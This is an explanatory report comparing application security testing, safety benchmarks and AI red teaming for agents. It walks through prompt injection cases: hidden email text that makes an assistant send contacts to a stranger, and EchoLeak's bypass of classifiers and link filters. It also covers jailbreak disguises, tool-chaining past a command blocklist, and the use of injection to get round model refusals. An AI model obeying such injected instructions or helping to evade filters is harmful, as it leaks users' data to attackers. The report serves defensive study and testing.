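# Automated AI Red Teaming Compared with Application Security Testing and Model Safety Evaluation

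## What are application security testing, model safety evaluation and AI red teaming?

Application security testing (AppSec), model safety evaluation and AI red teaming are three ways to look for faults in systems built on artificial intelligence (AI) models. In AppSec, testers look for software flaws by reading the code, probing the running program or attacking it under agreed rules. Model safety evaluation measures how often a model behaves harmfully or breaks a policy, usually on a fixed set of prompts (input texts). In AI red teaming, testers try to cause a harmful result by acting as an adversary or as a user who runs into a failure by accident.

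The three practices overlap because a fault in an AI product can lie in the model, in the ordinary software around it, or in the connection between them. A large language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that products such as chatbots and self-driving cars consist of one or more models inside many layers of software.

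### An email assistant and a stranger's message

An email assistant, for example, can read a person's inbox, look up contacts and send messages. The model inside it can't do any of this alone, so the developer supplies tools, which are ordinary functions that the surrounding software runs whenever the model writes a request in an agreed format. A model that acts through tools this way, with the result of one step feeding into the next, is an agent.

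Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the new messages into one long text and passes it to the model. One message, from a stranger, contains a harmless greeting and, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to look up the user's contacts and send them to an outside address. The user sees only the greeting, but the model receives the hidden text too. If the model treats the hidden text as an instruction, it writes a request to the contacts tool, gets the list back, and writes a second request to the mail tool. The software carries out both requests because the user has allowed the assistant to do both, so the stranger gets the contacts without needing a password or breaking into the mail server.

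*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's work, describes a simpler version of the case. A scammer's email makes an assistant show the user a malicious link, and the harm depends on what happens when the user clicks it. An assistant that can send mail can cause harm without the user clicking anything.

The stranger's message is an example of prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types the instructions, for instance to make the assistant reveal its system prompt. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) attributes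 much of the problem to models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Common methods include asking the model to play a character who has no rules and writing the request in an encoding that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover. Jailbreaks and prompt injections often use the same tricks, but the stranger's email is not a jailbreak, because the assistant is supposed to send mail and its only mistake was doing so at the stranger's request.

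### How testers look for flaws in software

Static code analysis examines a program's source code or compiled binary without running it. It produces warnings, often with a file and line number, where code matches a dangerous pattern or breaks a coding rule. NIST's 2021 minimum standards for software verification list buffer overflows (data spilling past the memory reserved for it) and openings for SQL injection as typical findings. Some warnings are false alarms, and the tools usually cannot determine whether a weakness is a real vulnerability or is already blocked elsewhere in the application. Still, they can reach code that other methods do not. For example, a static tool could find a mail server password left in the email assistant's code, which running the program probably would not reveal. Related tools list the outside libraries a program uses and check them against databases of known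 vulnerabilities.

Dynamic scanning needs a running program. A web application scanner presses buttons, fills in forms and varies its inputs, and it counts an abnormal response as a finding. Even a small sign can count, such as the name of an internal database table in an error message. Vulnerability scanners for networks and applications compare a system's responses with the signatures of known flaws. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from 2008, warns that such scanners often report vulnerabilities that do not exist. They can also rate several flaws as minor individually, even when an attacker could combine them into something serious.

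Fuzzing also runs the program, but with enormous numbers of generated inputs, only a tiny fraction of which cause problems. A mutation-based fuzzer alters inputs that already work, while a generation-based fuzzer builds new ones from a formal description of valid inputs. The choice affects how much of the program's code is tested. For example, a program will reject most random characters in a date field before it reaches the code that calculates leap years. Fuzzing usually finds crashes, and developers can save the input that caused each crash and run it again after every change to the program. In the email assistant, the code that opens attachments would be an obvious target.

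Penetration testing puts people in the attacker's place. The testers start with a target, some level of access and a set of rules. An outside test may give them little more than a list of network addresses, while an inside test may give them the access of a standard employee. NIST's guide divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and managers must approve the rules and goals before any testing begins. During the attack, the testers try to exploit the weaknesses they have found, and each success can send them back to discovery with more access. Findings must meet a stricter standard than in scanning, because testers confirm a vulnerability by exploiting it, while a scanner only checks whether it might exist. Penetration testing is also more expensive than scanning and risks damaging live systems. The guide suggests that one test a year may be enough for an organisation's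 network, with cheaper scans in between.

A cyber red team tests the organisation that runs a system as well as the system itself. According to NIST's *red team* glossary entry, the team has authority to imitate a potential adversary in order to improve defence by showing what successful attacks would do and which defences work. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under realistic conditions. The input is an objective, such as stealing customer records, and a working organisation with its staff and procedures. A finding may be a flaw in a program or a failure by the defenders to act on an alarm they saw.

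Penetration tests and red team exercises share a standard of proof that matters a good deal for AI. Both count a weakness as found only when an attack has produced a harmful effect that someone can observe. Exploitation-based testing means any testing that uses this standard. For example, a tester would have to show that an attack sent a user's contacts to a stranger's address, not just point to a line of suspicious code.

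### Safety and security

Security and safety are different concepts, and different communities work on them. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, takes its definitions of both from a NIST glossary. Security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm or damage a system. Safety is the property that a system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Only security, so defined, presupposes someone who means harm. The post's example of a safety failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. Its software sometimes carried out operations in the wrong order, and several patients died even though nobody had attacked the machine.

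By these definitions, the stranger's email is a security matter. If the assistant misread a doctor's message and told its user to take the wrong dose of a drug, that would be a safety matter. Jailbreaks don't fit neatly into either category. A user who coaxes weapon-making instructions out of a chatbot acts on purpose, as in a security attack, but endangers other people rather than the system. NIST's taxonomy of attacks covers such cases by adding a category for generative AI, "misuse enablement", to the older aims of disrupting a system, corrupting its results and stealing its information. Misuse enablement means deliberately evading limits that the owner has placed on the system's use.

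Industry usage is looser. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, use "safety" mainly for illegal and harmful content such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) say they wanted *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, the glossary behind the NIST definitions, to make readers aware of the several meanings in use. The glossary does not try to settle such differences, and it gives at least two definitions for 218 of its 511 terms.

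### Safety benchmarks and policy checks

A safety benchmark consists of a static dataset and a rule for scoring the answers. The dataset is a collection of test prompts that its makers wrote before they knew which system it would test. The evaluator sends each prompt to the model, records the reply, and has a judge decide whether the reply is acceptable. The judge may be a person, an ordinary program, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or another language model. The result is a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answered, and a single bad reply seldom matters much by itself. Because every model gets the same prompts, evaluators can compare rates between models and between versions of one model, which Bullwinkel and colleagues name as the method's particular strength.

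Government bodies have begun to publish advice on how to evaluate models well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, offers draft guidance for people who test language models and agents. It describes automated benchmarks as a common tool that is especially useful when time or expertise is short, but that cannot serve every purpose of evaluation. In July 2026 an international network of government AI testing bodies published a guide to evaluation that leaves red teaming out of its scope (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide describes red teaming as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and says that some of this probing can be automated, with refusal testing as an example. This example shows how small the difference between red teaming and benchmarking can be, since a fixed list of forbidden requests, sent to a model to see which it refuses, looks very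 much like a benchmark.

A policy check is narrower and tests only whether one input, output or action breaks a written rule. It compares a record of the behaviour with the rule and reports any violation as a finding. For example, the developer of the email assistant might forbid it to send contact details to any address the user has not approved. A checker could apply that rule to test logs or use it to filter each outgoing message in the live product.

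Rules about content are harder to write than rules about addresses. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that harm in a chatbot's replies is often a matter of judgement, so testers need a detailed policy before they can score replies. Microsoft's team has been working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for conversations with users in distress. The guidelines set out the scenarios to test, give examples to help testers tell acceptable replies from risky ones, and sort possible harms to the user by severity.

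### From war games to AI

The "red" in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game by Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red and the United States as blue. The idea reached computing in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Red teams became much more common in US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, both to test systems and to challenge planners' assumptions.

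Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fool classifiers. The term became more widely known after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The following August, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models at the hacker conference DEF CON, in a contest co-hosted by the White House. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the challenges ranged from getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem to making it reveal a fake credit card number. Contestants wrote prompts rather than breaking into computer systems, and people in both fields still disagree about whether that counts as red teaming.

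### What an AI red team does

NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would also cover much ordinary testing. Microsoft's practice is more specific. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each operation by the system under test, the actor the team imitates, the steps of the attack, the weakness that lets it work and the impact that follows. They advise teams to choose the impact first and then work backwards to the ways of causing it. For the email assistant, a team might start with the loss of the user's contacts and ask who could cause it. It could be a stranger who can only send mail, or a thief with the user's unlocked phone. Such a description of who attacks, what they want and what access and resources they have is called a threat model.

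The actor need not be hostile. In one operation, the Microsoft team imitated an average user of an image generator, who asked for pictures of a secretary and a boss without mentioning anyone's gender. The testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand to see whether the model produced stereotypes. They repeated each prompt because a generative model can respond differently each time.

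An AI red team therefore works from a system, a threat model and a goal. It reports any attack or ordinary use that led to the harmful result, along with the steps to repeat it. The testers may start from a list of known attacks, but they can also try others. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the system responds. For example, if the email assistant ignores an instruction hidden in white text, the next message can present the same instruction as a note from the company's IT department.

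Software can do much of this work. Typically, an attacking model writes prompts, the target responds, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. Microsoft's team built an open-source toolkit, PyRIT, that supplies ready-made prompts, rewrites them in different encodings, runs known attack strategies and scores the results. By October 2024, the team had tested more than 100 products, too many to test entirely by hand.

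Automated tools usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed. The figure means little unless it is clear which was counted. If a tool makes 100 attempts at each of 10 goals and succeeds 40 times in total, with at least one success on 8 of the goals, its ASR is 4 per cent by attempt and 80 per cent by goal.

### Two meanings of "automated AI red teaming"

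In this report, "automated AI red teaming" means automated attacks on AI systems. The phrase can also describe the use of AI to attack ordinary software, which is often what writers on computer security have in mind. Majumdar and colleagues list "AI-enhanced red teaming" among recent developments in cybersecurity, and Sinha and colleagues note that real attackers already use AI to automate parts of their operations. A program that composes hundreds of emails with hidden instructions and sends them to the assistant fits this report's meaning because its target is an AI system. An AI agent that looks for a flaw in the mail server's login page is attacking ordinary software, even if the assistant's own mail is behind that page.

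### The three kinds of testing compared

Each entry in the table describes the usual case. A penetration test, for example, is more similar to AI red teaming than a code scan is, although both are part of AppSec.

| | Application security testing | Model safety evaluation | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object tested** | Source code, libraries and the running program; in a red team exercise, the organisation as well | A model's replies, sometimes with its filters in place | A model, or the whole product with its tools and the outside material it reads |
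| **Source of test cases** | Patterns of known flaws, specifications, machine-generated inputs, testers' expertise | A static dataset and a written policy | A threat model, known attacks, and new attempts that respond to the system's behaviour |
| **Evidence of failure** | A suspicious stretch of code, an abnormal response, a crash or a working exploit | A judge's decision that a reply is harmful or breaks a rule | A harmful reply or action that an attack, or ordinary use, brought about |
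| **Typical output** | A list of flaws with their location and severity | A score or violation rate that allows comparison between models | A record of successful attacks with steps to repeat them, often with an attack success rate |

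## What does application security testing find in an AI system, and what does it miss?

Most of an AI product is ordinary software, and application security testing finds ordinary flaws in it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's AI red team found one in a product that used generative AI to process video. The product relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program, which allowed server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider gets a server to send requests that the outsider could not send directly. The testers scanned the services behind the product, uploaded a specially made video file and checked the replies for details of internal resources. The developers then installed a secure version of FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. Neither the flaw nor the fix involved the model. A tool that checks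 a product's libraries against lists of known vulnerabilities would probably have found the problem without an attack.

### Flaws in the software around the model

Application security testing also often finds missing access controls. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026, kept its data with the hosting service Supabase, and the key to the database was in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, explains that this is safe as long as the developer also sets rules for which rows of the database each user may read. Moltbook's developers had set none, so anyone with the key could access the whole database. According to Fortune (2026), outsiders could reach thousands of private messages, over 35,000 email addresses and the access keys of 1.5 million agents. Leaked keys are a separate problem, and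 GitGuardian, which sells software for finding them, counted 1,275,105 leaks tied to AI services in its 2026 report, 81 per cent more than the year before.

Some flaws arise in how the software uses the model's reply. A programmer who would never run a stranger's text as code may run a model's reply, even though a stranger can influence it. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular open-source agent whose document search tool passed part of the model's reply to a Python function that runs text as code. A user could put code into an apparently normal search request, and the agent's server would run it. The agent did not check the text before passing it to the function, and web application testers have looked for missing checks of this kind for decades.

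*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories about software that uses language models. Code injection was the most common flaw, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. The study found no type of coding weakness unique to language models. But advisories mostly record flaws that developers can fix by changing code, so they would show few problems of any other kind.

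The usual tools can miss even familiar flaws when they occur in an agent. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, with access to files, stored passwords and messaging apps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, ran two leading code scanners on the faulty code behind 217 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities. Semgrep detected 21.7 per cent of them and CodeQL 13.8 per cent, and together they detected 31.3 per cent. The counting was lenient, because any warning in a file that the eventual repair changed counted as a detection. The scanners' rules describe the operations of typical web applications, but an agent also builds prompts, loads add-on skills and passes a model's requests to tools. When the researchers added rules for such operations, detection rose to 66.8 per cent for Semgrep and 75.1 per cent for CodeQL. The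 added rules also produced many false alarms. Of 50 warnings about the current OpenClaw code that the researchers checked by hand, 6 were real.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

New rules can narrow that gap, but they do much less for prompt injection, because the model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. A database can make that separation, which is how programs prevent SQL injection. A website that looks up customers by name is open to this attack if it pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A parameterised query prevents the attack by sending the database a command with a placeholder and sending the visitor's text separately. The database settles what the command does before it fills in the placeholder, so it looks up the text as a name whatever the text contains. Code scanners can help enforce this practice by flagging places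 where a program pastes text straight into a command.

Although NIST compares the two attacks, prompt injection has no cure like the one for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C calls the comparison dangerous. A database engine handles commands and data differently, but a language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The developer can label part of the sequence as instructions and part as data, but the labels are only more tokens. In the post's example, a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The developer can't put the CV anywhere that would guarantee the model treats it purely as something to score.

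Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan that text with a detector first. David C expects these measures to make attacks harder but warns against any product that promises to stop them. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its higher ones. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and so mainly advises limiting what the surrounding software allows the model to do. For example, while a model is reading a stranger's email, it should have no more privileges than the stranger.

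David C argues that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fully fixed, but doesn't claim to have proved that a full fix is impossible. Bullwinkel and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful and expect layered defences eventually to make prompt injection about as manageable as buffer overflows are now. On either view, prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query for a scanner to check for.

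### Flaws that sit between tools

Some flaws in an agent can't be traced to any one line of code. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat et al., 2026) observes that security tools have been built for decades on the assumption that a program's code determines how its parts interact. In an agent, the model decides during each run which tools to call and in what order. The paper gives an example with three harmless tools. One reads an access key and keeps it in shared memory, another copies the shared memory to a log file, and the third uploads the log to an outside debugging service. If the model calls them in that order, the key leaves the system, although none of the tools was written to send the key anywhere.

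Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a program called an MCP server offer tools to any compatible agent. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with two tools. One runs any command that isn't on a list of dangerous ones, and the other writes files. An attacker can get a forbidden command past the check by using the second tool to write it to a file and the first to run that file. Neither tool's code calls the other, so a map of the program's calls contains no link between them.

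Zha and colleagues looked for such combinations with a system that uses a language model to judge whether each tool's output could feed another tool, then discards implausible answers with fixed rules. On a sample of 100 servers, it reported 20 dangerous chains, and analysts reproduced 19 of them in an isolated machine. Semgrep reported none because it examined each tool separately. In a second experiment, the researchers ran only the last tool in each of the 19 chains, with the same starting conditions and attacker privileges, and none of the harmful effects occurred. All 19 chains came from nine servers, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is, but they show that testing the final tool alone can miss it.

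### Repeating a test and trusting a patch

Rerunning a saved input is a good test of a repair only if the program responds to it the same way each time. An agent may respond to the same request with different tools, or with the same tools in a different order. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ChainFuzzer* on 200 sequences of tools from 20 open-source agents. They wrote a prompt for each sequence and ran it ten times. The agents followed the intended sequence in 27 per cent of runs, and only 9.5 per cent of the prompts worked five times in a row. After software revised the prompts based on what had gone wrong, the agents followed the intended sequence in 95 per cent of runs.

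A single clean result is weak evidence under these conditions. An attack that works 27 per cent of the time will fail nearly three trials in four. If the trials are independent, it will fail ten in a row about 4 per cent of the time. A developer who repairs the agent and sees the attack fail once can't tell whether the repair worked.

Patches to AI systems are also less final than patches to conventional software. Installing the new FFmpeg removed that flaw, whatever file an attacker uploaded. A new filter or more safety training may block the attack that testers reported but leave a reworded version working. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has some chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can make such a prompt harder to find, but by this argument it can't rule one out.

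### Three checks on the email assistant

Suppose a security team tests the email assistant before its release. A code scanner might report an old library, a mail server password in a configuration file or careless handling of attachments, and the developers fix all of these. Each line of the code that passes the stranger's message to the model and runs the tools is correct. A scanner with rules for agents could warn that a stranger's text can influence the mail tool, but that is true of any assistant that can read and answer messages, so the developers may well mark the warning as expected behaviour.

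A web scanner then tests the login page, the settings forms and the server addresses the assistant's app uses. It might find a page that shows one user's mail to another. The stranger's message arrives by email, so the scanner probably never sends anything like it. Even if it did, the server would return a normal summary with no error, so the scanner would have nothing to report.

For the permission review, a team member lists what the assistant may do and asks whether it needs each permission. It reads mail to summarise it, looks up contacts to find addresses and sends messages because users want it to reply. The user has agreed to all of this, so a reviewer who considers each permission separately could approve them all. A reviewer who followed the NCSC's advice would object that the assistant can still send mail while it is reading a stranger's message. That would be a valuable finding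 about the design, but it wouldn't show whether the model obeys the hidden text.

All three checks could therefore pass while the stranger's message still works. A penetration tester might catch the problem by sending the assistant a hostile email, though that test is close to AI red teaming.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. They named it EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends an employee one email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows instructions in the email and puts confidential information into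 a web address in its answer. The employee's app loads that address automatically, as it would load a picture, which sends the information to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

Several defences had to fail for this attack to work. The email got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier because it read like a business message addressed to a person. Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but recognised only some link formats. The app also blocked images from unapproved websites, so the attack routed its request through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses.

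The last two failures are conventional software flaws, and a security tester could have found either. Each might have looked minor on its own. A gap in a filter on Copilot's answers, for example, matters little unless an outsider can influence what the model writes. The model's mistake would also have done less damage if the information had had no way out.

Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. It also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which can browse the web and read a user's Gmail. In that case, the stolen data was sent from the provider's own servers, so security software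 on the user's computer or company network might have had nothing to record.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some links and pictures from outside messages before the model receives them. Such changes make it harder for an attacker to get information out, but they don't give the model a reliable way to tell a stranger's request from the employee's.

### Security testing built for agents

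Application security testing is adapting to agents, and some of its newer methods find flaws that the older ones miss. Many start from data-flow analysis, which traces whether text from an untrusted source can reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs commands. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this analysis to 75 open-source projects that use language models, and developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities. However, the analysis may report a path that the program can't follow in practice. Fuzzing can test this by running the program, but a conventional fuzzer changes bytes more or less at random, and random characters will rarely make an agent use a particular tool.

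AgentFuzz, the system that Liu and colleagues built, combines the two methods:

1. Data-flow tools list the dangerous functions in an agent's code and the calls that lead to them.
2. A language model reads the names of the tools along each path and writes a request that ought to make the agent use them.
3. AgentFuzz runs the request, records which code the agent executed, and scores how close the run came to the dangerous function and how well the request matched the tool's purpose.
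4. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a language model rewords the request. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code blocked the way, a solver works out what text would satisfy the condition.
5. Once a request reaches the dangerous function, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test command and checks that it arrives there.

Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of them. They were able to exploit all 34. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that relied mainly on code analysis, made 342 reports on the same agents, of which 10 were real. AgentFuzz took about two hours per vulnerability on average. To estimate what it had missed, the researchers examined 83 of the places it had passed as safe and found one real flaw, in which an agent stored the attacker's text and ran it only during a later exchange. Liu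 and colleagues report that the vulnerabilities have since received 23 CVE numbers.

The researchers found that some developers had relied on the model to block dangerous requests. TaskWeaver, an agent maintained by Microsoft, had a standing instruction that its planner "must reject the User's request if it contains potential security risks". In 14 of the 34 cases, the researchers had to use prompt injection to get round a model's refusal or an instruction like this one. The code behind the model had no adequate check to stop them after that.

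ChainFuzzer extends the approach to combinations of tools. It starts from a dangerous function and works backwards to the tools whose output could reach it. Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents they tested, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. When they switched off the part that links tools together, the total fell to 63. In 140 of ChainFuzzer's cases, the attack came through outside material, such as a web page, whereas AgentFuzz had assumed that the attacker was the agent's user. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* used similar fuzzing to look for requests that exhaust an agent's resources and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

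These methods also work on a large scale. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 public repositories of MCP server code and confirmed 106 new vulnerabilities, each with a prompt that made an agent trigger it. In a comparison test, the system missed 7.7 per cent of the flaws, while two earlier tools missed 63.8 and 73.1 per cent. However, the study excludes tools designed to do something dangerous, such as running any command the user gives, because a tool that works as designed has no flaw in its code. By that standard, the email assistant's mail tool has no flaw either, even when it sends the user's contacts to a stranger, because its programmers intended it to send mail.

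*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. A conventional fuzzer keeps an input for further variation if it makes the program execute a new branch of code. This works badly for an agent, because the same code runs whichever tool the model picks. VeriGrey records the sequence of tool calls instead. It hides instructions in material that the agent reads, keeps any version that leads to a new sequence, and counts a success when the agent carries out the hidden task. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, it showed a 33 per cent gain over testing without this feedback, with agents running on the older model GPT-4.1. If the email assistant looked up the user's contacts after reading a stranger's message, VeriGrey could register a new sequence even if the program had run no new branch.

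## What can a fixed set of test prompts not show?

Model safety evaluation usually relies on a static dataset, and for some jobs nothing works better. Sending a few hundred saved prompts to a model costs little, and anyone who has the set can repeat the test. Every model also gets the same prompts. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) contrast this with attack programs, which write different prompts for each model, often using unequal amounts of computing. Small changes in such a program's settings can also change its success rate considerably.

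Fixed tests are also good at catching regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests as goals. With the two attack methods used on all three models, 2.72 per cent of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent against its successor, Fable 5.1. But Franco had switched to a different attacking model before testing Fable 5.1, so some of the rise may come from the attacker, a possibility that running the same saved prompts on both versions would have ruled out.

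A fixed set can include attacks as well as plain requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. Plain requests about violent crime produced unsafe replies 1.56 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of the 11 categories of harm. The rewritten versions raised the rate to 16.67 per cent, the largest increase of any category.

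### The average attack and the best attack

A benchmark score is an average. Suppose, for simplicity, that every attack in a fixed set D has the same goal, and let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against the system under test. The benchmark then estimates

Average(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ s(a), summed over every attack a in D,

where |D| is the number of attacks in the set. A real attacker needs only one attack that works, so security depends on a different quantity:

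Best(B) = max s(a), over every attack a that the adversary can find within a budget B.

An adversary's budget may be a number of messages, hours of work or a sum of money. The adversary searches by watching how the system responds, so the attacks it can find within that budget differ from system to system.

In an invented example, the developers of the email assistant install a filter against messages phrased as commands. They test it with 1,000 emails, each ordering the assistant to send the user's contacts to a stranger. The filter misses two, and the assistant obeys both, so Average(D) is 0.002. An attacker can send up to 50 emails. The first 15 are commands, and all fail. The attacker then describes the transfer as a routine the user has already agreed to, and soon finds a version that works 19 times in 20, so Best(50) is at least 0.95. Testing another 9,000 commands would make the developers'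 estimate of 0.2 per cent more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 95 per cent.

If the adversary can obtain the attacks in D, Best(B) is at least Average(D), so a bad benchmark score is a warning. But Average(D) sets no upper limit on Best(B), so a better attack could still succeed against a system with a good score.

### Old attacks, and defences trained on them

One reason for the gap is that developers train their defences on published attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a prompt injection filter trained on a limited set of injected texts comes to depend on their surface features, such as the use of commands, and can miss a reworded attack. The paper describes the same weakness in agents trained to ignore injections, if the training examples come from a handful of templates.

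Franco's results show that the old attacks can reveal little about recent models. Six fixed disguises, including ciphers and role-play, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 against Fable 5. Even if every success involved a different request, the disguises would have worked on about 1 per cent of the 7,826 requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2 per cent for Fable 5. Franco's tree search, in which an attacking model drafts several prompts, keeps the most promising and rewrites them, succeeded on 8.5 per cent of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0 per cent against Fable 5.

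A defence can do well on an old set without any training on it. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple defence in which a second model rewrites each tool's output to remove suspected instructions before the agent reads it. On AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that VeriGrey's makers also used, the standard attack never succeeded against this defence. The researchers then tried a sequence of stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one had failed, and the combined success rate reached 30 per cent. Against PromptArmor, another defence that uses a model to find and remove injections, the rate rose from 8 to 75.5 per cent. Seven new templates accounted for 64 percentage points of that rise before the attacker had adapted anything to the defence, so newer fixed attacks would have exposed much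 of PromptArmor's weakness.

A model may also refuse a known jailbreak because it recognises the form, regardless of the request it contains. Three of the five larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones. The models may have recognised the disguises, but they may instead have failed to understand them, or the judge may have failed to decode the replies. The results don't show which of these explains the difference.

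### Harms that nobody has listed yet

Someone must think of a harm before they can write a test prompt for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks "measure preexisting notions of harm" and so can't be relied on when a model gains a new ability. For example, Microsoft's team tested whether a persuasive model could run a scam. The testers used a jailbreak to make a model accept the task, gave it information on persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation with its victim, a risk that a list of forbidden questions would probably not have revealed.

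A team can write prompts for such a harm only once someone has found it by other means. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend using red-team findings in new benchmarks. A test set may also omit familiar harms. Maple and colleagues point to a leaderboard that covers weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking but not hate or self-harm.

### Missing tools, data and permissions

A set of prompts tests what a model writes, but the harm a product can do also depends on what the model can access. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare using the same model to help with creative writing and to summarise patient records. Its benchmark score would be the same in both jobs, but the second is more dangerous. A chat benchmark may also show that a model tends to follow hidden instructions, but it can't show whether the model would leak a user's contacts if it doesn't include any. Test prompts can also overstate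 the risk, because an attack that works on the model alone may fail against a product with good filters.

Benchmarks for agents supply simulated tools and data, but faults in the simulation can distort the score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench gave agents the attacker's tools even when the agents hadn't selected them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6 to 9.3 per cent. In AgentDojo, another benchmark, some injected texts replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill. The agent then failed the user's task whether or not it obeyed the attacker, which made some defences look more harmful to ordinary work than they were.

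### Attackers choose their inputs

Sampling works when the sample resembles the cases that come up in use, but attackers deliberately look for cases unlike those in the sample. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts both text and images, and found that it usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the same kind of instructions were placed over an image. A text-only test set of any size would have missed this.

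The attacks that work also change as models improve. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often decode text that smaller ones cannot. An encoded attack may therefore fail on a small model and succeed on a larger one. Maple and colleagues suspect that models' inability to decode the requests helps explain why encoded attacks had low success in their benchmark.

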